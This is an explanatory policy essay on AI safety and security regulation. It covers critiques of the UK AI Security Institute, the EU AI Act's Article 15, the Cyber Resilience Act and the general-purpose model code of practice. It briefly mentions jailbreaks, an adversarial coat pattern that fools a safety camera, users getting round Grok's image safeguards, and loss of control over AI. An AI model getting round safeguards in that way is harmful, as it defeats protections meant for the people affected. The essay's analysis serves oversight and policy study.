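Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the dangers of using AI in defence, but warned that superficial tests could lead to these systems being declared safe too early. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. When the government announced the institute's new name,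 it also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates.

### Have AI developers weakened safety methods?

Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West argued more broadly, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with looser ones. They call this "safety revisionism". The paper is mainly about military AI, but its examples also apply to civilian products.

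One example is the safety case, traditionally an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Legislators and regulators first decide, on society's behalf, how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then have to show that their design stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

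Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the target, when the target should come first. In a process plant, this would be like using the argument about the shut-off valve to decide how often the vessel may burst. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has defined the catastrophe or said how small its probability must be.

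In cybersecurity, red teaming means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such tests can't show that a model is safe for a particular job, just as aviation authorities can't certify a "generic" vehicle. They say the British institute's capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, resemble the American military programme they criticise.

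The institute's record partly supports them. It mostly tests models rather than finished products, so its results could not show whether an email assistant leaks its user's mail. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is useful information about one safeguard, but the institute has no agreed standard for how many hours would be enough.

The criticism also has a limit, because the government said when it founded the institute that the tests would not declare any system safe. The institute does not replace a safety assessment when it reports a dangerous ability, but a minister or a company might wrongly treat its report as one, which is the danger described in Khlaaf's February statement.

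The older methods would not fill the whole gap either. Starr's limit and the integrity levels used in process plants work well for faults whose frequency engineers can estimate, but not for attacks like the one on Petro Rabigh. A regulator could reasonably demand a maximum failure rate for a medical chatbot's ordinary answers, but setting a maximum annual rate of biological attacks would do very little to help a developer work out how strong its classifiers must be.

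Khlaaf and Myers West themselves warn that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make security worse, because safety and security are closely connected. That warning applies to the institute's new name if the name eventually changes what its staff look for.

### The opposite imbalance

A few years earlier, the imbalance was often in favor of safety. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's 2023 report on its language model Llama 2. A word count is a crude measure, since a report can describe attacks without using the word "security". But Qi and colleagues also found that reports of the time seldom discussed attacks on models systematically.

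They also give an example from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their products, but the FDA still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. A general duty to make products safe had not been enough to make companies think about attackers, which is a reason for a law to mention both safety and security explicitly.

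### Three requirements in one article

The EU's AI Act does name both. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of three qualities throughout their life:

- **Accuracy.** The system gives correct results often enough for its purpose, and its instructions state how accurate it is.
- **Robustness.** It copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by switching to a backup.
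- **Cybersecurity.** It resists outsiders who try to change its use, results or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

The article applies the intent test by treating robustness as mostly about accidents and cybersecurity as about attacks. A company has to meet all three requirements, for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so high accuracy cannot make up for weak cybersecurity.

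A system can be high-risk because it protects people in a regulated product, such as a lift, or because the Act lists its use, such as choosing between job applicants. An ordinary email assistant meets neither condition, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act can prove

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for most software and connected devices. Under its Article 12, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a high-risk AI product can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. Both the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must satisfy that act's security requirements. The declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting EU rules, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15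 requires.

Without the last condition, a manufacturer might qualify for the shortcut with sound passwords and regular updates but no defence against an image designed to fool its AI. According to the act's introductory text, as published by Springlex (2024), the manufacturer must consider risks to an AI system's resilience when assessing cybersecurity. The shortcut covers only the cybersecurity requirements that the declaration addresses, so the manufacturer must always provide separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

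In 2026 the EU repeated this rule in the AI Act itself. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the purpose was to make the link between the laws easier to see and that their relationship stays the same.

The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a product before sale. If an outside body is involved, it can also check the product against the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, provided the authorities have confirmed it is competent to do so.

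Products whose security matters to many other systems are an exception. For example, if network management software controls part of a country's critical digital infrastructure, the AI Act might let its maker check it internally, while the Cyber Resilience Act might require an outside check. The stricter security procedure would then still apply to the security requirements. The *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) contained a version of this exception for "critical" products. The final act divides them into "important" and "critical" products, and some critical ones may need a European cybersecurity certificate.

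The shortcut also does not apply to products outside the Cyber Resilience Act, such as medical devices. The maker of a high-risk medical AI system has to show directly that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### One camera in a lift

Suppose a company makes a camera whose AI recognises people and stops moving equipment before it hurts them. A lift manufacturer installs the camera above its doors. The procedure, once all the rules apply, would go roughly like this:

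1. **Classification.** The camera is there to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component. EU law requires an outside body to check lifts, so the camera is also a high-risk AI system. Software that only predicts which floor people want would not be, because its purpose is convenience.
2. **Accuracy and robustness.** The manufacturer tests how often the camera overlooks someone, including children and people in wheelchairs, and what happens if the lens gets dirty. It might decide that the doors must stay open when the picture is unclear.
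3. **Cybersecurity.** The manufacturer looks for ways to attack the camera. A printed pattern on a coat might make the AI overlook the wearer every time, even if it overlooks other people only once in 10,000 times. The manufacturer also checks whether an outsider could install false software. It puts the results into its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act.
4. **Outside check.** The body that examines the lift also examines the AI requirements and the company's quality management. If it has the necessary competence, it checks security as well.
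5. **After the sale.** The manufacturer keeps looking for accidents and vulnerabilities, and supplies security updates.

The manufacturer can therefore use one procedure and one outside body, but it still needs separate evidence about a dirty lens and about a deceptive coat. This is close to the coordinated process that Johnson and Kelly recommended, and the laws set where the two kinds of assurance connect.

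Article 9 of the AI Act partly answers Ladkin's question about conflicting requirements. Companies must consider how the measures for different requirements affect each other and find an appropriate balance. If a security update slows the camera, the lift manufacturer has to take that into account. But the article doesn't specify who decides, so the manufacturer still has to give somebody that authority.

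EU reporting rules connect the two subjects again after a product is sold. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. If the attack seriously injures somebody, the manufacturer must also report it under the AI Act, normally within 15 days. The response team passes the information it receives to the authority that supervises the product. For high-risk AI, one authority enforces both laws, so it should see both reports.

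### The same camera in a press

The company also sells its camera to the maker of an industrial press, and the camera stops the press if a hand comes too close. Until July 2026 the press would have followed much the same route as the lift. The 2026 regulation then moved machinery to a group of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own laws.

Article 15 therefore no longer applies directly to the press. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an explanation published as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, points out that the protection has moved rather than disappeared.

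| | Camera in a lift | Camera in a press |
|---|---|---|
| Law with the AI requirements | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission adds them |
| Security under the Cyber Resilience Act | Required, and can satisfy part of Article 15 | Required, but may not count towards the new machinery requirements |
| Procedure before sale | The lift procedure, extended to AI | The machinery procedure |

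The press maker still has to deal with attackers in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. It therefore treats security as a condition of safety, as StJohn-Green and Wetherill did for process plants. An attack that stole the press's production figures without endangering anyone would be covered only by other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act.

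The instruction to the Commission doesn't mention the Cyber Resilience Act, so it is unclear whether press manufacturers will get the same shortcut as lift manufacturers. One camera could need two differently organised sets of documents, even though the danger is much the same whether it fails to detect a hand in a press or a passenger in a lift.

### Dates and standards

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the new timetable, which delays most requirements for high-risk AI. The main dates for safety and security are now:

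| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and of children |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring |
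| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products such as lifts |

For hiring systems, the two laws start to apply nine days apart. The lift manufacturer must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act almost eight months before Article 15 applies to its camera.

The EU delayed the AI requirements partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

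No such standard exists yet for any of the three qualities in Article 15. The standards bodies are preparing two documents for this one article, one on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. The 2026 regulation also tells the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Press makers can rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own standards on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that these are not yet available, while the basic health and safety requirements still apply.

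### Safety and security in the code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect the EU on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

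The chapter requires every signatory to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They write one framework for managing all of these risks and one report on each model before release.

Within that common process, the chapter separates the protections. Safety measures reduce the danger from what a model does, and they must withstand jailbreaks. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model, and a company must state which attackers it plans to withstand. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is a safety measure, even though it is meant to stop hostile users. The code uses the protection test here, whereas Article 15 uses the intent test, so a company that applies both has to translate between two meanings of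 "safety".

The report on the model nevertheless covers the protections together. A developer that assessed the classifiers and the model's storage in unrelated documents could easily miss that the classifiers are useless once somebody steals the model.

European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance, although the Commission calls the code comparable to such standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

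### Where content harms belong

Most content harms fall outside both Article 15 and the code's four named dangers. EU rules on AI accuracy and cybersecurity are unlikely to apply when a chatbot insults a grieving customer, for example. Defamation and consumer protection laws may cover some harmful answers. The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating X, covers the risks of very large online platforms.

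EU law covers bias more clearly than the British institute's remit does. From December 2027, makers of hiring tools will have to examine their training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The 2026 regulation also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

Under the new bans on sexual images, a company may not sell an AI system intended to make them. It also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round them, and the company must correct reported misuse. A developer therefore needs to test for this content harm with both plain requests and jailbreaks, as the Grok case suggested.

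For images of adults, the bans cover only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so they would not cover many of the bikini pictures that users requested from Grok. The introductory text allows testing for images of child abuse where national law gives testers a legal defence, which removes one obstacle to testing image generators in those countries.

For AI built into a very large platform, regulators are to start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X's assessments did not cover Grok. The Commission can still investigate under the AI Act, but it may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This requirement protects companies' rights in legal proceedings but limits the sharing of findings that a coordinated process needs.

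### A new remit and a shared procedure

Since Britain changed its institute's remit in February 2025, the institute's main work has not included harms such as a model discriminating against job applicants. The new remit broadly fits the rule suggested by the case of dangerous biology answers, that security methods suit severe harms involving a determined adversary. However, the institute also studies models that might cause harm on their own.

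The EU instead combined the procedures but kept the requirements separate. The lift manufacturer can use one outside body and reuse its security evidence, but it must still show that the camera recognises people, copes with faults and resists attack. Keeping these requirements separate makes it less likely that one kind of failure will be overlooked. It also makes the process more complicated, as the press maker's case shows, and the EU's main requirements for high-risk AI will not apply until 2027 or 2028.

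The British institute began testing models in 2023, and ministers could change its priorities with an announcement. It can already tell a developer about a dangerous weakness, but it has no legal power to stop the model's release. Once the EU rules for lift cameras apply, European authorities will be able to keep a non-compliant one off the market.
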